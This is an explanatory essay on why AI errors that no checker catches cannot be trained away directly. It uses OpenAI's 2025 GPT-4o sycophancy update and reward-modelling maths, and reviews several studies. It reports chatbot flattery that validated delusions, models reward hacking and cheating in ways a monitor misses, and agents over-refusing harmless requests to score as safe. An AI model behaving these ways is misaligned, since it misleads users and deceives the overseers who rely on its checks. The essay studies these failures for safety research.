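# Unknown failure modes in AI systems: why errors that no one observes cannot be trained away directly, and how they are found

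## Known and unknown failures, and three ways an error escapes notice

Developers mostly correct an AI system's errors by having people, automated tests or other AI models mark outputs as wrong, then training the system away from the marked outputs. An unknown failure mode is a recurring kind of error that the developers have not described, so nobody has built a check for it. Errors of a familiar kind can also go unmarked. In both cases, developers cannot directly train the error away, and a popular system may reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone notices the error.

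### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

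A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and a set of reward signals gives each response a rating, called a reward. The training procedure adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shape how the final model behaves.

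In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal that used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes to the chatbot's memory and to how recent its data was, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, gave a similar explanation, that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

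OpenAI evaluated the new version in several ways before release. An evaluation is a test that people use to make decisions about a model, such as whether to launch it. Unlike a reward, it does not itself change the model. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It treats the scores as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, aimed mostly at harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

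The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's staff referred to the version that won the test as HH. People in the test liked its answers better, and it made them likelier to return every day.

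The staff who talked to the model were less happy, though accounts of their concerns differ. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, that some worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss this problem. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and its testers' unease, and it chose the numbers, which it has since called the wrong decision.

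People complained immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". After watching early usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

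### From an output to a training signal

From here on, an error means an output or action that is wrong by the standard the developers intend, whether or not anyone notices. A checker is whatever marks an output as acceptable or not. It can be a person, a suite of tests, an AI judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate a response. Developers usually correct an error in several steps. The system has to produce the error where a checker will examine it, the checker has to detect it, and somebody has to record the checker's mark. The developers then have to act on that record, for example by lowering a reward, correcting a training example or postponing a launch. The April update went wrong at more than one of these steps.

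Checkers are therefore used in two ways. Some supply rewards that change the model during training, thousands or millions of times, without anybody reading the individual verdicts. Others supply evaluations to people, who may weigh the results or ignore them. In the April update, thumbs-up ratings from flattered users served as rewards and made flattery more likely. The testers expressed unease in their evaluations, but this changed nothing until after the launch.

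A failure mode is a recurring kind of error with a common description or cause, such as flattering the user or inventing references. It is known if the developers have described it and can look for it, whether or not they measure it, and unknown if they have not described it. Because this depends on what a particular group has thought of by a particular date, a failure mode can be known at one company and unknown at another, and an unknown one can become known within hours.

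Sycophancy was a known failure by any reasonable reading. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had named the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It also had a written rule in its published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and gives examples of compliant and non-compliant responses. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models adhere to such documents, treats the Model Spec as prohibiting the April behaviour, though OpenAI's own word is "discourages".

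### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Writers on AI often call undetected failures "unknown unknowns", a phrase that Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. When a reporter asked about evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, Rumsfeld distinguished things "we know we do not know" from "the ones we don't know we don't know" (transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). Engineers in American aerospace and defence had used the expression since the 1960s, sometimes shortening it to "unk-unks".

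In machine learning the phrase has acquired two meanings, and confusing them leads to the wrong remedy.

The first meaning comes from research on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories and usually attach a confidence score to each answer. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines a known unknown as an input that the classifier gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown as one it gets wrong with high confidence. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in those pictures, so the classifier may learn to go by colour alone. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) uses the phrase in the same way.

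Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a common arrangement in which a person checks only the photographs the model is unsure about. This catches many errors with little human review, because confidence does tend to track accuracy. But nobody checks the errors the model makes with high confidence, such as the white dog. Researchers have developed ways to find these errors, including paying people to look for them.

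The second meaning concerns what people have left out. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, uses "unknown unknowns" for aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture at all, and argues that there will always be some. A person can list many conditions for a car engine to start, such as enough fuel, enough battery power and working components, but the list must also include that there is no potato in the tailpipe. AI researchers call the impossibility of listing every precondition of an action the qualification problem, and the impossibility of listing every consequence the ramification problem. Dietterich adds that even if a complete model were possible, nobody would want to train one, because a more complex model needs correspondingly more data to reach the same error rate.

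Dietterich's argument is about the machine's model, but it also applies to the developers' list of possible failures. That list is also a finite description of an open-ended world, and there is no reason to expect it to be complete. An unknown failure mode, as defined above, is an unknown unknown in this second sense, applied to the developers' list instead of the machine's model.

The two meanings overlap. In *Beat the Machine*, an early paper on confident errors, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) quote Rumsfeld and then ask whether there might be a kind of hate speech that the builders of a filter did not consider. A filter may well be confidently wrong about the kind its builders overlooked, but neither property implies the other. A filter can be confidently wrong about a familiar kind of racist page and uncertain about a novel one. The model's confidence scores can't show whether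 a failure mode is known, because that depends on what the developers know. It is safer to use separate terms, "high-confidence errors" and "unknown failure modes".

### Unsampled, unlisted and convincing errors

An error is undetected when no checker marks it, which can happen in three ways. An error is unsampled if testing never included the input that triggers it, unlisted if it occurred in testing but no check covered that kind of error, and convincing if a checker examined it and passed it as correct.

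Hate-speech filters show how easily an error stays unsampled. Attenberg and colleagues consider a firm that wants to keep advertisements off hateful web pages and has a classifier that is right 95% of the time on hateful and harmless pages alike. Suppose that one page in a thousand is hateful. The hateful pages it misses then make up 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 of the total, or one in 20,000. A reviewer reading pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to expect a single miss, and would also find around 1,000 harmless pages that the filter had wrongly blocked. A review of 2,000 pages would most likely contain no missed hate speech at all. The remedy is more samples, since the reviewer would recognise a hateful page at a glance and hate speech is already at the top of the list.

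The source of the additional samples matters too. Another ten thousand photographs from the collection with only black dogs will not contain a white one, so the samples have to come from the inputs the system will receive in use, or from a deliberate search for failures. Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute in many applications. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a bank eventually hears about card fraud from the customer, whereas a firm that has classified a hateful page as harmless usually never finds out.

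An error can go unlisted even when it is in plain view. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces most of this to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage that personality in training had scored responses with creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses where the personality was switched off.

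No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. One goblin in an answer is harmless, and OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming at first. Still, this was a recurring behaviour that nobody had intended, and the evidence was already in the training records, where OpenAI could later compare responses with and without the words. Collecting more samples would not have helped, because the behaviour was not on the list of things to check for. Once somebody had supplied the two words, counting them was trivial. The remedy for unlisted errors is therefore a wider list, but widening it on purpose is hard because someone has to think of each new entry first. *Hodoscope* (2026) tries to help by bringing forward unusual patterns of behaviour that no existing rule or judge was designed to detect, and leaving people to decide whether they are errors.

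A convincing error escapes notice even though the checker examines the right output and looks for the right kind of error. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a conversation in which ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. Suppose he had been asked to rate the answer for accuracy. A person without the mathematics to test such a claim can judge it only by its tone and fluency, and both made this one seem credible. A thousand more ratings from people in the same position would not expose the error, but would make the average look more trustworthy. Adding "false mathematical claims" to the list of errors to check for would not help either, because the rater would already have been asked about accuracy. Catching the error requires a better checker, in this case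 a mathematician or a program that can test the formula.

Developers who misjudge how an error escaped notice can spend a good deal of money without learning anything. They can at least estimate the gap left by unsampled errors, because they know how many cases they examined, but a convincing error is recorded as correct.

### The GPT-4o case under these definitions

Sycophancy in the April update was a known but unmeasured failure mode. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for it, meaning no test required before release. The company was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made any of that work part of its launch process. A failure mode can therefore appear in a company's written rules without being among the things the company checks for.

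How the errors escaped depends on the checker. They had been sampled, since test users and staff had both talked to the new version. They were unlisted in the offline evaluations. For users in the A/B test, a good many were presumably convincing, because those users saw the flattering answers and liked them. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The expert testers did notice something, and according to the Times had even named it, but they were overruled. Better sampling, lists or checkers would not have fixed that. As part of its response, OpenAI undertook to block launches on the strength of qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

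The unmeasured part was comparatively easy to fix because OpenAI already knew what to measure. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on them had begun before the launch and now had to go faster. In the meantime, the lack of a measure still caused problems. OpenAI returned its users to a late March version, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had himself complained were too sycophantic. The company kept GG partly to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

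A second gap, in the monitoring of live conversations, took longer to close. OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, although staff had debated the risks to emotionally vulnerable users as early as 2020. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but this count doesn't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused. After August 2025, when a new default model had replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI's safety team checked a statistical sample of conversations for signs of mental health problems. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people at ChatGPT's size.

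## Why training acts only on errors that are recorded

Every answer a model gives is either right or wrong, and a checker either accepts or rejects it. Let A be the share of answers that are correct and accepted, F the share that are correct but rejected (false alarms), D the share of detected errors and U the share of undetected ones. The four shares add up to 1, and

true error rate = D + U.

Developers cannot calculate this figure because they do not know U. They can calculate the share of answers that the checker rejects, D + F, and training reduces this quantity, called the loss. Reinforcement learning instead raises the average reward, which is equivalent if an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0.

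At each step, training computes the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a loss of D + F pushes against detected errors (D) and false alarms (F) but not against undetected errors (U). The push against false alarms can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in reinforcement learning, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct.

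How training treats an undetected error depends on why it went undetected. An unsampled error occurs on prompts outside the training set, so the loss does not include it. A convincing error occurs on a prompt in the training set, but the checker accepts the answer. Because the four shares add up to 1, reducing D + F is the same as increasing A + U, so training gives a convincing error exactly as much credit as a correct answer. An answer with an unlisted error gets whatever credit the rest of the answer earns.

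Training can still make undetected errors rarer or more common as a side effect. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so when training makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely, and some of those may be wrong. Unlike a lookup table, which stores its answers to each prompt separately, a neural network also uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update made for one prompt therefore changes the network's behaviour on others, and the loss does not ensure that this change is for the better.

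### Keeping only the answers that pass

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, makes detected errors on 30% and undetected errors on 10%, and the checker raises no false alarms. The developers discard the rejected answers and train the model to imitate the rest. Out of every 100 answers they keep 70, of which 60 are right and 10 are wrong. If the trained model reproduces that mixture, its accuracy rises from 60% to about 86%, its detected errors fall from 30% to zero, and its undetected errors rise from 10% to about 14%.

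| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 85.7% |
| Detected errors (measured error) | 30% | 0% |
| Undetected errors | 10% | 14.3% |
| True error | 40% | 14.3% |

The training removed almost two thirds of the errors. Measured error has fallen to zero, but one answer in seven is still wrong. Undetected errors have become more common because the same 10 are now among 70 answers instead of 100. Repeating the procedure changes nothing, because the checker now accepts every answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the general rule that if a model keeps trying until the checker accepts, its accuracy approaches the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Here that share is 60/70.

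The 14.3% figure assumes that every question has the same 60/30/10 mixture. Suppose instead that the model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong, and that its error on each of those 40 is detected three times in four. The overall figures before training are the same. If training then makes every answer pass, the model will give an undetected wrong answer to all 40. Measured error falls from 30% to zero, while true error stays at 40%.

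*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) has a formula for the cases in between. If the model answers a question correctly with probability α, and the checker accepts wrong answers with probability ε, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

In the example, ε is 25%, because the checker passes 10 of the 40 errors. The formula then gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as 14.3% for a question the model gets right 60% of the time, 69% for one it gets right 10% of the time, and 96% for one it gets right 1% of the time. In the paper, human experts also re-marked accepted answers, with the questions grouped by how many attempts the model had needed. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts, and AI judges underestimated it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had earlier modelled resampling with an imperfect checker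 by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones. Accepted answers are least trustworthy on the hard questions, where developers most want extra sampling to help.

### The same ratio after reinforcement learning

Filtering is a crude method, and one might hope that reinforcement learning does better. In its standard form it maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model after it, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved between the two. The constant β sets how strongly the procedure discourages such movement. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, restate the well-known solution. The best possible model gives an answer y with reward R(y) the probability

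π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*), and since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, the maximum is at π = π*.

Now compare two answers to the same question by dividing one probability by the other:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

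If y₁ is correct and y₂ is a convincing error that goes undetected, both receive the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio does not change. A model that starts with six correct answers for each undetected error therefore keeps that ratio, whatever the value of β. With β = 0.5, the 60/30/10 mixture becomes 81.0% correct answers, 5.5% detected errors and 13.5% undetected errors. As β approaches zero, these shares approach 85.7%, 0% and 14.3%, the same result as filtering.

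Actual training runs do not reach this optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers often leave out the explicit KL penalty, and that methods which train on the model's own samples tend to concentrate on a subset of its answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the maximisation of average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. The six-to-one ratio will therefore drift in practice, but the reward does not favour drift towards the correct answer. If the convincing error was already the model's usual answer to a question, the narrowing could eliminate the correct answer altogether.

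### Occasional misses and consistent ones

All of this assumes that the checker passes the same error every time. A checker that passes each wrong answer with a 25% chance is much less of a problem. A wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.25 and a correct one gets 1, so training over many samples favors the correct answer.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works this out for random checker errors in general. It defines J as 1 minus the probability of accepting a wrong answer minus the probability of rejecting a correct one. If J is above zero, training pushes the share of wrong answers towards zero, and the noise mainly slows this. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate. Experiments broadly agree, though some models tolerate noise better than the theory alone would explain, and others worse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers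 reversed the reward on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still positive.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a checker consistently misses. Two small models were trained on long decimal sums with a checker altered to also accept answers close to the right one. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. The training method samples several answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average, so when all of them earn full reward, there is no difference to learn from. Accuracy stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker. Using the accurate checker in one step out of ten mostly fixed this, because answers that were close but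 wrong then sometimes lost reward.

Errors that a checker consistently misses do not always become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi describe programming tests with gaps that let some incorrect programs through. The gaps added 8.37 points to the training reward but hardly changed accuracy on separate tests, and the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps. Training may make such errors more common if the model can learn to produce what its checker wrongly accepts, but undetected errors can survive training even if it does not make them more common.

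Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested the central claim most directly. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to solve number puzzles by writing code, in a setting that also let it cheat in several ways. Before this training, it cheated on 4.7% of attempts. A monitor detected one kind of cheating and missed the others. When the researchers penalised what the monitor flagged, that kind disappeared, but the model cheated in another way on about 26% of its outputs. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The researchers point out that someone relying on the monitor could have concluded that the model did not cheat at all. They chose settings in which penalties fail like this, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

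### Indirect routes

Developers cannot train an undetected error away directly, in the sense that no term in the loss penalises it, but they may still be able to reduce it indirectly.

Training can reduce unrecorded errors indirectly, mainly through generalisation, in which training on scored behaviour also improves behaviour that nobody scored. To encourage this, Ward and colleagues added two sets of new neurons to a model. When a monitor flagged an output, training updated only one of the sets; otherwise it updated both. The monitor never altered the reward, so evading it earned no extra reward. After training, the researchers deleted the set that had been updated on flagged outputs, and cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, including the kinds that the monitor could not recognise.

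This result may be less encouraging than it looks, because in the number puzzles there may have been few undetected cheats to remove. While both sets were active, the model was already earning full reward through the detectable kind of cheating and could gain little by discovering another. This can't explain the results of all the researchers' experiments, but they consider their evidence for the other explanations limited. They add that the method can fail if what the model learns from detected cheating does not carry over to undetected cheating.

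Generalisation can also spread errors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to game programming tasks and found that its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detectors transferred between sycophancy and needlessly long answers with scores of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but transfers to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Mitigation followed the same pattern, so a fix seems more likely to work on failures similar to the one it was built for. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on two other programming benchmarks, though less often on the harder one.

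Developers can try to make generalisation more likely by training for a broad quality such as honesty instead of penalising particular false statements. This helps with errors that the model could have avoided by saying what it believed, but not with errors that come from false beliefs. For those, developers can train the model to express calibrated uncertainty, so that it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. But this training also needs marked answers. In the 60/30/10 example, the checker accepts 70% of the answers, so a model calibrated against the checker's verdicts would learn to report 70% confidence when it is right only 60% of the time.

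Developers can also design a system so that a class of error cannot occur. Ward and colleagues had a version of their puzzles without the code that the model could tamper with, which made that kind of cheating impossible. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. But Lean cannot certify that the formal statement of a theorem matches the problem somebody meant to solve, as Gupta and Joshi point out, so somebody still has to check the translation. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

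Of these routes, only design can offer a guarantee without anyone measuring the error, and only for the class of error it covers. Developers who rely on generalisation have to know whether it happened. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so human approval does not show that the work is correct. For example, one might train an AI system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because predictions are easy to mark, and hope that it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may not help, and nobody can measure how well the skill has transferred without some way of judging the experiments. The two possible solutions the paper identifies are a theory good enough to predict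 generalisation and a better way of evaluating the task itself.

### Automated researchers and ten named failures

Researchers can measure how far generalisation reaches where good tests already exist. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this for ten failures, each with several public benchmarks (standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule). They had AI agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, invent the fixes. The agents were built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, they worked on a small open model, of roughly two to seven billion parameters, that still had plenty of room to improve.

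| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's stated belief | Pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in an adversarial wrapper | An unseen family of wrappers |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | A model acting through tools |
| Power seeking | Gaining power covertly or harmfully | Unseen games |
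| Deception | Stating what it privately knows to be false | Other incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | A different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Choices in text adventures |
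| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

After four agents had surveyed the literature, five others worked in parallel on each failure. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents could read one another's results and continued until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data.

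For each of three to five training benchmarks, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

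One further benchmark for each failure was hidden from the agents, and it had to test the same mechanism as the training benchmarks in a different setting. For deception, the training benchmarks measured whether a model lies under pressure. A test of whether it lies when the user asks it to would not have qualified, because that counts as a different mechanism.

The scores rose for all ten failures, and for each one the top-ranked method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In tests with Petri, a tool that has one AI model probe another in conversation, the trained models behaved better for almost every failure and conversation length.

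The size of the improvement varied widely. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the method chosen for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap on the training benchmarks, but the chosen method lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the ranking did just as well. Past a certain point, higher benchmark scores apparently brought little improvement in open conversation, though Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to be sure. Scores for following instructions also fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the capability check used samples too small to reject drops of that size.

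For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Giving new teams of agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

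In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were optimising directly for this audit, so the score is weaker evidence of generalisation than the audit scores in the main study.

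### Why a single benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues also ran a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks it had never been scored on. The negative figure means that the trained model did worse than the original on that benchmark.

The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

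A benchmark has a finite set of cases in a recognisable format, so a model can improve its score by learning features of those cases that have little to do with the failure. It can also improve its score by refusing more requests. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed far more of the gap than those they accepted, 80.1% against 28.6% on one and 95.2% against 43.1% on the other. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Combining several benchmarks with different formats and scoring rules, so that none can be neglected, leaves fewer shortcuts and makes a real change in behaviour the easier way to raise the score. However, Chen and colleagues found that transfer depended on which benchmark they used and was hard to predict, and they recommend training on as many as possible.

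In the loss described earlier, each extra benchmark moves some errors from U to D. The method still acts only on the errors it scores, but those errors now have less in common besides the failure itself.

### Failures with no benchmark

A method that fixes one failure could make another worse without any effect on its score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two week-long experiments on larger models in which a Petri audit scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The agents improved all ten with few serious trade-offs between them, but their methods repeatedly made the models less helpful. On the smaller of the two models, the best method that passed every check scored 21.61, while the highest-scoring method reached 48.02 but failed because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the check for such refusals. The researchers had added this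 check beforehand because they knew that refusing is the easiest way to look safe. Without it, the agents would have had a strong incentive to choose a model that refused far too much, because its higher score would have counted as progress.

The main experiments are good evidence that improvements generalise within a named failure. The improvements held up on new data, in new formats, in open conversation and in larger models, and the agents could not aim at the hidden benchmarks. But the researchers chose each hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the training ones, and wrote the instructions for each audit with the same failure in mind. So the results cannot show whether a model trained to be less sycophantic also improves in some way nobody has described. A stricter experiment would train on nine failures and measure the tenth. Even that would be an imperfect guide to unknown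 failures, because all ten have benchmarks, and people tend to write benchmarks for failures they have already noticed.

Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the problems their approach leaves open. A failure may have no benchmark because it first appears in the newest models, or because it was too minor in weaker ones to seem worth measuring. Without a benchmark, the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". In the earlier equation, such a failure lies entirely within U.

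One proposed research agenda has three parts. The first would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that reliably brings it out. The second would estimate the probability of very rare failures accurately enough for agents to reduce it, even when hardly any examples are found. The third would build a forecaster, a model that predicts which failures the next generation of AI systems will have. It would learn from past generations by using what was known about one system to predict the failures that appeared in its successor. Developers could use the forecaster to decide which tests to build first and to flag risky data before training on it.

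The transcript method works only after somebody has found the failure, and estimating how often a rare failure occurs requires a description of what to count. Only the forecaster could help before anyone has seen the failure. But it would be trained only on failures that people eventually noticed and recorded, so it would probably be weakest on the kinds that people still miss.

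## How optimisation can favour errors that look correct

When a checker gives a convincing error the same reward as a correct answer, training doesn't change the ratio between the two. But a hurried rater may reward a fluent wrong answer more than a correct one that is terse, hedged or hard to follow. Training then makes the wrong answer more common and the correct one less common.

Suppose a checker accepts a persuasive wrong answer with probability p and a correct but unpersuasive one with probability q. Each round of filtering and retraining then multiplies the ratio of persuasive errors to correct answers by p/q, so that

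ratio after n rounds = starting ratio × (p/q)ⁿ.

If p is smaller than q, the persuasive errors die out. If p is larger, they eventually take over, though more slowly when the difference is small.

### Accuracy can fall while approval rises

This example uses the earlier mixture of 60% correct answers, 30% obvious errors and 10% persuasive errors, but the checker now accepts 70% of the correct answers, 5% of the obvious errors and 80% of the persuasive ones.

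| Rounds of selection | Correct | Persuasive errors | Obvious errors | All errors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 15.5% | 2.9% | 18.4% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 18.0% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 75.5% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 24.5% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 61.2% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 20 | 29.3% | 70.7% | 0.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |

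The first round cuts total error by more than half. After the second, hardly any obvious errors remain, and further selection mostly replaces plain correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. By the eleventh round the model is wrong more often than it was before training, even though the acceptance rate, which is all the developers can see, rises in every round.

Reinforcement learning behaves in a similar way. If persuasive errors earn an average reward of 0.8 and correct answers earn 0.7, the ratio of persuasive errors to correct answers in the theoretically optimal model is exp(0.1/β) times the original ratio, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 0.5, the ratio grows by a factor of only 1.2. With β = 0.05, it grows by a factor of 7.4, so persuasive errors would outnumber correct answers even if correct answers were originally six times as common. Light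 optimisation can therefore bring most of the benefit and little of the harm, but developers who cannot measure accuracy will not know when to stop.

The checker in this example misjudges 27.5% of the original model's answers. A checker that gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of answers is slightly less accurate, yet after five rounds with it, 99% of the model's answers are correct, compared with 75.5% with the first, biased checker. Random mistakes average out, but a systematic bias favours the same kind of wrong answer every time, so extra samples make the problem worse.

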